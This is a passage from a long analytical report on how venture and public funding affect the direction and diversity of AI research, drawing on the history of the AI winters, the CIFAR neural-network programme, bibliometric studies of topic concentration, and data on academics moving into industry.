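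Financing risk gives venture-backed AI labs another reason to prefer quick results, because a lab with nothing to show may fail to raise its next round.

### The hardware lottery

Money also changes which ideas are easy to test. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. For example, researchers had developed many of the core methods for neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them too slowly. The breakthrough came around 2012, when researchers trained large networks on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that happened to be very good at doing many multiplications at once.

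A funding boom can reinforce the advantage of ideas that happen to suit existing chips. These ideas produce results, the results attract money, and the money pays for more chips of the same kind and better software to run on them. Suppose $5 million buys ten experiments on an idea that suits the chips, but only one on an equally promising idea that doesn't. Most investors would sensibly fund the first idea, which would make its next experiments even cheaper.

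Established companies supply much of the money for chips, so an AI spending boom can drive this loop without venture capital. The loop is wasteful if the disadvantaged idea would have done at least as well on hardware built for it and the gain would have justified building that hardware. This is hard to check because the hardware does not exist. Existing chips also make unusual research cheaper when it relies on similar arithmetic.

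### When crowding is the right choice

Concentration can be right when one direction is better than the others. Crowding looked like a mistake in the ten-team illustration because we assumed that one team was certain to succeed, which is a poor description of exploratory research. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of solving the problem it works on, independently of the others, and that solving A is worth 1,000 to society and solving B is worth 60. The tenth team on A raises the chance of a solution by 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 2.7 percentage points, which is worth about 27. The same team would produce an expected 12 on B, so all ten teams should work on A.

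If each team has a 30% chance of success, the tenth team adds only 12 on A but would add 18 on B, so one team should move to B. The teams all choose A in both cases, so an observer can't tell whether the crowding is wasteful just from seeing everyone on one topic. Concentration is easier to justify when the problem is hard, provided the teams try different methods, because ten teams using the same method are likely to fail together.

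Many attempts in one direction can also produce knowledge that others use. Lensman (2025) studies how firms build shared knowledge by innovating, which can make one firm's work more useful to the next, in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2025) finds that a planner who values long-term growth should put more research into sectors whose results many other sectors use. If better language models help chemists and programmers, some of what looks like crowding may be a good investment.

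Competition can even encourage variety. In Letina's *The road not taken* (2016), firms choose among equally promising approaches to one invention, only one of which will work. The cheapest approaches attract the most firms, which would then have to compete with each other to sell the result. This gives a firm a reason to pay more for an approach its rivals have ignored.

The total amount of research matters as well as its direction. In *Innovation*, a review of the field, Bryan and Williams (2021) conclude that society gains much more from research than the firms that fund it do, even after accounting for races between firms and sales they take from one another. A boom that pays for much more research could therefore be worthwhile even if it draws too many researchers to the same topics. But this conclusion describes an average across the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about the value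 of a tenth lab working on the same kind of model.

Crowding may also lower the quality of the work. *Competition and Quality in Science* finds that structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other molecules, do poorer work on projects with more competition.

Finally, researchers can learn from each other's attempts only if they hear about them. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that a firm benefits when its competitors work in the wrong direction, so it keeps its dead ends secret and the competitors repeat them. Ten secretive AI labs may all run the same failed experiment, when publishing the first failure could have saved the others years of work.

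## What did earlier booms and busts do to AI research?

AI research has been through two cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment. The first ended in the 1970s and the second after 1987, and people in the field call the lean years that followed "AI winters". Governments paid for nearly all the work in the first cycle, so it shows what happens when a public funder loses patience, not how venture investors behave. Venture capital helped fund the second, alongside a great deal of military money.

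### The first winter

In the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid for most American AI research and asked for little in return. MIT's Project MAC, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing.

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept its new policies. George Heilmeier became director of DARPA in 1975 and demanded "deliverables" and "milestones" from every project.

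During the 1970s, the DARPA office that funded AI and other computing research shifted its budget from basic to applied research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped paying for, reports that about 60% of the office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied research early in the decade. By 1980 the split was 42% to 58%. The office's total budget stagnated under DARPA director George Heilmeier, so applied work grew at the expense of basic work.

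Speech recognition and robotics lost the most. Heilmeier favoured projects such as a simulated naval command centre and Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main programming language of AI research. However, the National Research Council found that funding for the three leading centres (MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon) hardly fell. Researchers there did have to promise more specific results.

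British researchers fared worse. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded academic science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His survey, which took him two months, opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) and sorts AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text. Category C was computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the two and covered general abilities like hand-eye coordination, language and common-sense problem solving.

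Lighthill saw respectable progress in categories A and C but very little in B, and doubted that there were good reasons to fund B. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that faces ten choices at every step has a hundred possible paths after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that works on a toy problem can easily fail on a real one. This was a fair criticism of the programs of the time. But category B was the most exploratory part of the field, since nobody knew whether general abilities were achievable or what they would be good for.

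The Lighthill report was probably not the only cause of the cuts that followed. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the research council steered this supposedly independent survey from the start, and that Lighthill had long believed the best research stays close to practical problems. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), researchers at Edinburgh, one of the two main British centres, were also asking for an expensive American computer, and the council seems to have worried about the cost.

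By 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff, as Williams (2024) recounts. It grew quickly again after 1983, when the government launched the Alvey programme in response to a Japanese plan for intelligent computers. Lighthill later claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but this is hard to reconcile with the department's size in 1979.

### How speech recognition survived

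DARPA started a five-year speech programme in 1971, at $3 million a year, to build systems that could recognise continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. One system may well have met the target, but the agency and the researchers had never agreed on how to test whether a system had met it. DARPA declined to fund a second phase.

Two Carnegie Mellon students in that programme, James and Janet Baker, relied on statistics, such as the probability that one word follows another, while most groups gave their programs rules of English and information about the speaker. The Bakers' system soon outperformed the others. In 1975 they moved to IBM, one of the few organisations still working on speech recognition, where their program needed about an hour to decode a sentence.

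The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because it seemed slow to sell anything, and joined a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. Exxon gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. They then founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom projects, government contracts and simpler products until it released a program for natural dictation in 1997.

The Bakers took 22 years to get from their doctorates to that product, more than twice the life of a venture fund. Their work survived because two large companies and the government paid for it at different times and because the Bakers kept moving, but few researchers would have been as persistent or as lucky.

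### The expert-systems boom

The boom of the 1980s turned fifteen-year-old exploratory research on expert systems into products. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, often as "if … then" rules, and applies it to new cases. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had 475 rules and took twenty person-years to write. The idea goes back to DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules that a Stanford group led by Edward Feigenbaum began in 1965 with public money.

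One early success was XCON, which Carnegie Mellon delivered to the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in 1980. It helped configure customers' orders, and the company later estimated that XCON saved it $40 million a year. Startups multiplied, and some offered students $30,000 a year to leave graduate school. Feigenbaum set up a master's degree at Stanford that taught enough AI to build applications but not enough for a research career.

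Symbolics, which grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, sold Lisp machines. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which Feigenbaum helped found, sold tools for building expert systems. IntelliCorp started in 1980 as a genetics software company with venture funding, and switched to expert systems when too few biologists paid for its service. Teknowledge's twenty founders put in a few thousand dollars each, and at first the company got most of its income from consulting.

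In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. It aimed to produce intelligent machines, including a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The National Research Council credits the programme with attracting a tremendous amount of venture capital and industry investment. If so, venture investors were partly following the government, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of venture funding from those of government funding.

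The public half of the boom is much better documented.

| US federal funding for AI ($ millions) | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86.0 |
| Applied research in Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 115.0 |
| Other applied research | 12.5 | 73.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274.0 |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled in four years, but funding for applied research tripled, raising the applied share of the total from 58% to 69%. Whether the extra money for basic research matters more than its smaller share depends on whether it had to compete with applied projects for the same people. The $30,000 salaries suggest that it did.

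The budget categories are only a rough guide to which research was exploratory. DARPA's first contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, worth $1.8 million and $1.3 million, came from the applied side of the budget. They called for a general-purpose tool that could reason about any subject once someone had loaded the relevant knowledge, and nobody knew whether such a tool was possible.

Neither company managed to build it. Teknowledge's version came late and could not combine all the abilities the company had promised. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, left for Stanford in 1987 in search of more stable funding. The remaining researchers each worked on their own part, and nobody made the parts fit together. When the DARPA money ran out, Teknowledge closed its research division, and both companies went back largely to consulting and custom software. The research had not met its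 own goals, so ending it may have been the right decision rather than a result of investors' impatience.

### The bust after 1987

The market for Lisp machines collapsed because ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, became powerful enough to replace them. Customers also found that a small change in knowledge or working practice could make an expert system useless. Roland and Shiman add that startups could not deliver products as fast as their venture investors expected. The bust therefore had technical causes, and the field would probably have lost funding even if investors had been more patient.

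DARPA cut back at the same time. Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University who took over its computing office in September 1987, thought that expert systems succeeded through clever programming in narrow fields, not through a general principle of intelligence. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz cancelled the self-driving vehicle and cut funding for expert systems, but protected the development of faster computers. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a government-wide supercomputing effort absorbed Strategic Computing after about 1990.

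Schwartz wanted practical results, as Heilmeier had in the 1970s, but he also wanted new approaches. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers presented measurements of their progress, he replied that there were no new ideas in their work. The office started small programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, which had been out of favour for years. According to Swarthmore College's *Military Funding*, DARPA proposed in 1988 to spend $390 million on neural networks over eight years.

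A bust can therefore help exploratory research if it discredits the dominant approach and a funder still has money for alternatives. In the venture data for recessions, early-stage investors moved toward companies closer to making a profit. Schwartz, with no investors to repay, could fund work that was further from profit.

Expert systems survived the bust as products. By one estimate, more than 12,000 were in use in 1997, and companies built many others into ordinary software, often without mentioning AI. Speech recognition also did well. DARPA returned to it in 1984 with annual tests on shared material, which settled the old argument about measurement. Every group could see which techniques worked best and quickly adopted them. The National Research Council notes that this may also have narrowed the range of approaches, which is the danger March's simulation illustrates.

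### Neural networks and the Canadian programme

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, so nobody has to write rules for it. Most AI researchers lost interest in the approach around 1970. It came back in the mid-1980s and then lost favour again in the 1990s, when other statistical methods often worked as well with less trouble. (Lighthill, oddly enough, had been fairly kind to neural networks, but as theories of the brain and not as a way to build machines.)

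Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks throughout this period. In 1987 he moved from the United States to the University of Toronto, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (now CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. CIFAR is a charity funded by Canadian governments, foundations, companies and individuals. Canada's public research council for science and engineering also supported his work.

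In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) quotes the proposal, which had the very open-ended aim of learning how the brain interprets what it sees and building machines that learn in similar ways. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, so its members had four to six years between renewals.

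The programme cost about $10 million over its first ten years, most of it from taxpayers. DARPA's contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, including a renewal that its manager requested in 1986, add up to about $11 million, unadjusted for inflation or exchange rates. Sandusky names eleven early members. Even with no other members and no overheads, $1 million a year would have given each only about $90,000, far too little to run a laboratory, so their universities and other funders must have paid for most of the research.

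The money did pay for regular contact between researchers who had few allies at home. The early members included Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The programme also ran a summer school, which had 28 students in 2005 and has since taught more than 2,700. At CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), Hinton and Bengio lectured on networks with many layers, and other speakers covered human vision. CIFAR now describes its contribution as "connective tissue". That description fits the budget, but CIFAR is not a neutral source, since it raises money partly by telling this story.

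### Was the programme decisive?

Hinton and two Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, made the 2012 breakthrough with graphics chips when they won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained their network on two of the chips, using about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled at Princeton and then Stanford.

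Without the chips and the photographs, CIFAR's members might still be a little-known group with an interesting theory. But any laboratory could buy the chips and download the photographs, so they explain when the breakthrough came better than why it came in Toronto. The breakthrough also required people who knew how to train large networks and believed it was worth trying. CIFAR helped keep such people in touch and train new ones.

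Other people had the same skills, however. A Swiss laboratory outside the programme trained neural networks on graphics chips and won image-recognition contests in 2011. At Bell Labs, which a telephone company funded, LeCun had developed much of the network design that Krizhevsky used. If CIFAR had turned down the 2004 proposal, somebody would probably have achieved a similar result within a few years.

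Secure jobs may have mattered more than the programme. By 2004 Hinton had been a professor in Toronto for most of the previous 17 years, and research on neural networks had already survived its most unpopular period. A tenured professor can keep working on an unfashionable idea without anyone's approval, although students and computers still cost money. But CIFAR had helped bring Hinton to Toronto with the 1987 fellowship. The programme probably brought the breakthrough forward and made it more likely to happen in Canada, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that neural network research would have died out without it.

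### The directions nobody remembers

Neural networks are famous because they worked. Suppose twenty funders each give $10 million to a different unfashionable group, and only one group succeeds. Its history will read much like CIFAR's, with a small grant, stubborn researchers and a huge payoff, but the funders will have spent $200 million in total to get that success. That could still be an excellent bargain, but we can't tell from the story of the one success, because it leaves out how many other groups were funded.

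Large failures usually leave some record. The US government stopped funding machine translation in 1966 after years of poor results, and historians have described the general-purpose expert system in detail. But a small group that spends ten years on a failed idea leaves a few papers that nobody cites, and funders have little reason to publicise such failures. Roland and Shiman complain that DARPA quietly dropped Strategic Computing without accounting for its results. They suggest that perhaps 85% of the agency's projects fail, which would mean one success for every six or seven projects.

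Some ideas abandoned in the 1970s or after 1987 might have worked with another ten years of support, and nobody can count those either.

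## Has published AI research become less diverse?

Published AI research has probably become more concentrated on favoured topics since the late 2010s, although the amount of work on other topics has kept growing. Several studies have counted papers by topic, and some have compared company papers with university papers. None measures venture funding, so they can show that research narrowed while investors were putting money into AI, but not that the investment caused the narrowing.

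### How to measure topic diversity

To measure diversity, researchers first sort papers into topics. Many use a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "patient", "clinical" and "healthcare", and treats each group as a topic. The share of papers on topic i is pᵢ, and these shares add up to 1.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ pᵢ²

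It is the probability that two papers picked at random are on the same topic, so a high value means low diversity. Shannon entropy runs in the opposite direction and is highest when all topics are the same size:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four equal topics have a Herfindahl index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the Herfindahl index rises to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 and entropy falls to 0.94.

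Entropy changes more than the Herfindahl index when small topics disappear. Suppose a single topic with 30% of papers replaces the three small ones. The Herfindahl index rises only from 0.52 to 0.58, but entropy drops by about a third, from 0.94 to 0.61. Entropy is therefore more useful for measuring unfashionable research, which mostly consists of small topics.

Neither index considers how different the topics are. The Rao–Stirling index does, by giving each pair of topics a distance dᵢⱼ between 0 (identical) and 1 (nothing in common):

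R = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The sum counts every pair of different topics in both orders. The result is the average distance between the topics of two randomly chosen papers. In the table, four topics 0.9 apart could be language, robotics, logic and vision, while topics 0.2 apart could be four ways of training a language model.

| Topic shares | Distance between topics | Herfindahl | Entropy | Rao–Stirling |
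|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 70/10/10/10 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 70/10/10/10 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

On the Rao–Stirling index, a field with one dominant topic and three very different small ones is more diverse than a field split evenly among four similar topics.

These indices measure how varied paper topics are, not why researchers chose them. A company could spread its product research evenly over many topics, while many teams could do exploratory research on the same one. Falling topic diversity is therefore only indirect evidence of a decline in exploratory research.

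### AI papers up to 2020

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the diversity of AI papers on arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Its data run to August 2020. It used the Herfindahl index, entropy, the Rao–Stirling index and a measure by the economist Weitzman that adds up the distances between topics, regardless of how many papers each has.

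Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and was flat from 2017 on every measure except Weitzman's, which levelled off earlier. The main result is this plateau, although the title of their paper, "A narrowing of AI research?", suggests a decline. They conclude that diversity has stagnated and "perhaps even started to decline".

They checked whether their methods had produced this pattern. In one test, they identified AI papers partly by citations rather than only by the words in their abstracts. In another, they applied a different topic model to 50,000 papers. In the last, they used 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, because the original data contained far more recent papers than old ones, which might have led the topic model to favour recent topics. They ran each test twenty times with between 200 and 400 topics. The results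 were broadly the same: diversity rose in the mid-2010s, then levelled off and, on some measures, declined.

In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) found an earlier turning point in a larger dataset. They sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and approaches 1 when a single topic dominates. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, so journals and conferences began to grow more concentrated just when arXiv was becoming more diverse.

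The two studies may disagree because different researchers started using arXiv at different times. About 94% of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues analyzed date from after 2012. If whole communities, such as computer vision researchers, began posting on arXiv around that time, the papers there would have become more diverse even if AI research had not. Taking the same number of papers from each year does not correct for this. The journals and conferences are probably a better guide to the years around 2012. Both datasets are consistent with little or no growth in diversity by the end of the decade.

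### Are company papers narrower?

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to all the others. A larger collection tends to contain more topics, so they repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Company papers were less diverse on every measure the researchers used.

Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind (which Google owns) and Facebook published the most company papers, so the money behind these papers came largely from established companies' profits. Klinger and colleagues note that their name matching may have missed smaller organisations, and that including startups might have made the company papers more diverse.

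The difference is much less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Companies were less diverse in 15 of the 18 estimates, which used different measures and methods, but only five of those 15 were more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. The least diverse organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide.

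Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendation systems and making graphics chips run faster, while universities published relatively more on medical scans, epidemics and the legal and ethical questions around AI. The company topics look a lot like product research, but a topic's name isn't enough to show whether the work was product research.

Company papers made up a minority of the field, so their direct effect on its overall diversity was limited. Their influence on other researchers could matter more. Company papers received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic, year and number of institutions, and around 60% had a university co-author. If other researchers follow highly cited work, companies could narrow the field without publishing most of it, but Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive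 and did not test this.

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two broad AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. The 1,919 papers with both company and university authors did not differ significantly in content from the rest. So working with a company doesn't necessarily lead academics to unusual topics. However, the joint papers would also resemble the rest if the whole field had moved toward company interests.

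### Language models after 2022

Neither of the two large topic studies covers the rise of large language models. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by five leading conferences, three on machine learning in general, one on language and one on computer vision.

| Papers at the five conferences | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
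|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 8,733 | 12,121 | 19,800 |
| With language-model keywords | under 340 (under 4%) | 944 (8%) | 3,720 (19%) |
| Without language-model keywords | over 8,390 | 11,177 | 16,080 |
| On diffusion models | 128 (1%) | 757 (6%) | 2,101 (11%) |

Language models went from a minor topic to nearly a fifth of all papers in three years. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, grew almost as abruptly. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, grew much more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, or about 6% of the total in both years.

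Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is concentrating on fewer themes, most clearly at the language conference, where the five largest topics have taken a growing share of papers. But they did not calculate a diversity index for the whole field. New topics also appeared within the large ones. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, rose from one in 2023 to 97 in 2025.

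Other datasets show similar topics growing and shrinking. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that the fastest-growing topics between 2019 and 2024 were in vision and language models, while several older machine-learning topics declined. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports growth in work on safety, on agents and on models that combine text with images, while work on machine translation and on methods for analyzing networks was flat or falling.

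Keywords can exaggerate how much research questions have changed. In 2019, a researcher working on translation would probably have used "neural machine translation" as a keyword. In 2025, a researcher working on the same problem might use "large language model" instead, and a keyword count would show one fewer paper on translation. Whether research has narrowed therefore depends on whether "topic" means a problem or a method for solving it.

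Software engineering researchers have changed their tools much more than the problems they study. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) classified problems and methods separately in 4,790 papers from three conferences between 2018 and 2026. By 2025, more than half of the papers involved AI, but 92.6% of the AI papers published since 2023 addressed problems that the field was already studying before 2023.

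That can still be a loss of diversity. If everyone uses the same method, even on many different problems, they may all get stuck at the same point. Only 4.3% of the AI papers in software engineering questioned the dominant approach or developed alternatives to it. Saghi and colleagues classified the papers with a language model that agreed with human coders on this kind of judgment about 85% of the time, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but coding errors could not easily explain such a large imbalance.

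### Shares can fall while topics grow

All the indices above use shares, which can be misleading when a field grows this fast. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic that fell from 25% to 10% of the total over that period would still have more than tripled in size, from about 611 papers to 1,980.

The whole field can look much narrower in the same way. If the four equal topics in the earlier example each had 611 papers in 2017, and the split was 70/10/10/10 by 2025, the Herfindahl index would have doubled even though every topic had more than tripled. Something like this happened after 2022, when the number of papers without language-model keywords nearly doubled. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that share-based measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

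Some topics shrank in absolute terms. At the language conference, the number of papers levelled off or fell for several traditional problems, such as working out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. In software engineering, AI papers accounted for 93.1% of the growth in annual output, and the number of papers without AI fell in 12 of the 21 problem areas.

The data from Muntakim and colleagues can't distinguish a fall in a topic's share of papers from a fall in the number of papers on it. The team aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per year from each of three research communities, regardless of how many each published. A topic that shrinks in the sample has lost share, but it may well have grown in total.

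A topic's share of research matters most when topics compete for a fixed resource, such as experienced supervisors or places in a small doctoral programme, but its survival depends more on how many researchers are active in it. A topic that falls from 25% to 10% of the papers at a huge conference is in no danger, but one that goes from ten papers a year to three may lose the people who can review the work and teach it. Klinger and colleagues suggest that future research should estimate the minimum level of activity a topic needs. Until someone does, we can't use a diversity index to identify which small topics are at risk.

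### Computer science compared with physics and mathematics

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by comparing the scientific terms in the full text of papers. The distance between two papers ranges from 0, if they use the same terms equally often, to 1, if they have no terms in common. For each year from 2015 to 2025, the study averages this distance over 100,000 random pairs. This is the same idea as the Rao–Stirling index, but every paper is its own topic, so papers don't have to be sorted into topics.

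The average distance between computer science papers fell at a nearly constant rate, by 0.016 over the decade. It barely changed in physics and mathematics. Up to 2022, the decline in computer science was about seven times as fast as in physics and nearly twelve times as fast as in mathematics.

A fall of 0.016 is large for this measure because two random papers share very few terms. The average distance was around 0.98, so the overlap (the gap between 0.98 and 1) was only about 0.02. The fall started well before the public began using large language models in late 2022 and slowed slightly afterwards, so researchers writing with those models can't have started it. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to computer science converging on deep learning and generative AI.

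But this result covers all of computer science, and AI's growing share of the subject could produce it even if AI research itself did not narrow. As an invented example, suppose the average distance stays at 0.95 between two AI papers and 0.985 for any other pair. If AI papers make up 30% of computer science, 9% of random pairs consist of two AI papers, and the overall average is 0.982. If AI grows to 60%, 36% of pairs do, and the average falls to 0.972. That fall of about 0.01 is more than half of what Bekkerman and colleagues measured, although the diversity of AI papers in the example has not changed.

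Reference lists may explain another part of the fall. "Neural information processing systems", the name of a large AI conference, rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms in computer science papers, presumably because more papers cite work presented there. Bekkerman and colleagues found that standard phrases about licences and funding caused most of an apparent loss of diversity in medicine and biology, and removed these phrases. They did not make the same correction for computer science.

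### Papers with Big Tech funding

Most of this research identifies company influence through authors' employers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) instead used the funders that authors thanked in their acknowledgements. It covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of which acknowledged company funding. Despite its title, it counts any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, not just the largest technology companies.

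| | Company funding | Other funding | No funding listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations received | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the papers they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Share of their citations going to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

The large difference is in citations. It does not show that company money makes a paper more influential, because companies may choose researchers who were already well known or topics that were already popular. The correlation between type of funding and citations was also weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 2%.

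The differences that suggest narrowness are much smaller. Company-funded papers had citations that were a little more concentrated by field and only about three months newer than those in papers with no listed funding. These fields are very broad, such as linguistics or signal processing, so a paper could cite a wide range of AI methods and still look narrow.

Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, which is why Gnewuch and colleagues describe company-funded research as insular. But papers in the other two groups cited their own group even more disproportionately, so if insularity is a problem, company funding doesn't seem to be its main source.

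Acknowledgements probably provide little information about venture capital. Authors use them mainly to thank outside funders, but a startup pays its researchers with money it has raised, and its papers may not mention the investors. The study mainly provides evidence about corporate support for published research.

### Venture money or a better method?

The timing gives little support to the idea that research diversity simply follows venture funding. US venture funding peaked in 2021, fell by more than half by 2023 and then recovered, but the average distance between computer science papers kept falling at a nearly constant rate. The number of papers on language models almost tripled between 2022 and 2023, while venture funding fell.

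Funding cycles could still affect the diversity of published research. Those funding totals cover startups of every kind, and investment in AI may have held up better than the rest. Research also takes time to reach a conference, and eleven yearly averages are too few to reveal the effects of one or two funding cycles. The data on AI papers end in 2025, before the record funding of 2026.

AI research may have become more concentrated because researchers adopted a better method, which they might have done even without investors. Concentration in journals and conferences began to rise around 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests. Diffusion models became popular after researchers published an influential version of the method in 2020. Language models spread to computer vision, where they had been absent before 2020, as expected of a method that is useful for many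 problems. In papers with no listed funding, almost as large a share of citations went to the ten most-cited fields as in company-funded papers. If this explanation is right, much of the concentration may have been sensible, since having many researchers work on the same approach is wasteful only under certain conditions.

However, money can help make a method better, as the hardware lottery illustrates. By 2025 deep learning had received far more work than any alternative, so its superior results don't show what the alternatives could have achieved with equal support. It may take both an early technical success and a later large increase in funding to explain how concentrated research has become.

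Separating the effect of venture money from that of a better method would require a change in funding unrelated to the quality of the research. The study of startups in hot markets used fundraising by buyout funds for this purpose, and a similar approach might work for papers. If buyout fundraising predicted faster growth in topics that startups could turn into products than in equally promising topics that they couldn't, venture money would be a likely cause. If both grew at the same rate, the better method would be the more convincing explanation.

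Even that test would cover only published work. Companies limit what their researchers can publish, so a lab that stopped releasing its more unusual results could make AI research look narrower without changing what its researchers worked on.

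## What happens to research when academics move to companies?

AI researchers who leave universities for companies publish far fewer papers and take out more patents. It is harder to tell whether they also do less exploratory research. Most of the evidence concerns people who joined large, established companies, so it shows the effect of those companies' profits more than that of venture capital.

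### Where AI researchers work and what they earn

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks.

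The number of academic AI researchers in the data grew from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

The pay gap widened most among the highest-paid researchers. The table shows how much a researcher had to earn, in 2015 dollars, to be in the top 1%.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
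| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The true gap is probably larger, since the records leave out researchers' unexercised stock options. For most people, though, the gap is much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men typically earned about $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities, and women earned $113,000 and $77,000. The academic figures are lower than they would otherwise be because they include some doctoral students and part-time teachers.

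Top pay in industry began rising sharply in the 2010s, around the time neural networks began winning image-recognition contests. Companies may therefore have raised their offers because the research had become more valuable to them, rather than because they had more money to spend.

### Papers and patents after the move

To measure how leaving academia affects a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved between universities in the same period, matching them by age, field and year. Academics who stayed put would have been a poor comparison, because people who change jobs may be more ambitious or less happy than those who don't.

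| | Before the move | Relative change three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.09 | −65% |
| Chance of publishing in a given year | 65% | −30 percentage points |
| Patents per year | 0.06 | +530% |
| Chance of patenting in a given year | 4% | +6 percentage points |

The rise in patents is large only relative to a low starting rate of about one patent every 17 years. At these rates, the average academic who leaves publishes about 1.4 fewer papers a year and gains about 0.3 patents. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 2 to 18 times the original rate.

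The two groups' output followed similar trends before they moved, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. But an academic who has lost interest in writing papers may well prefer a company, and would have published less in a new university post too. Part of the 65% could reflect that choice rather than the effect of working at a company.

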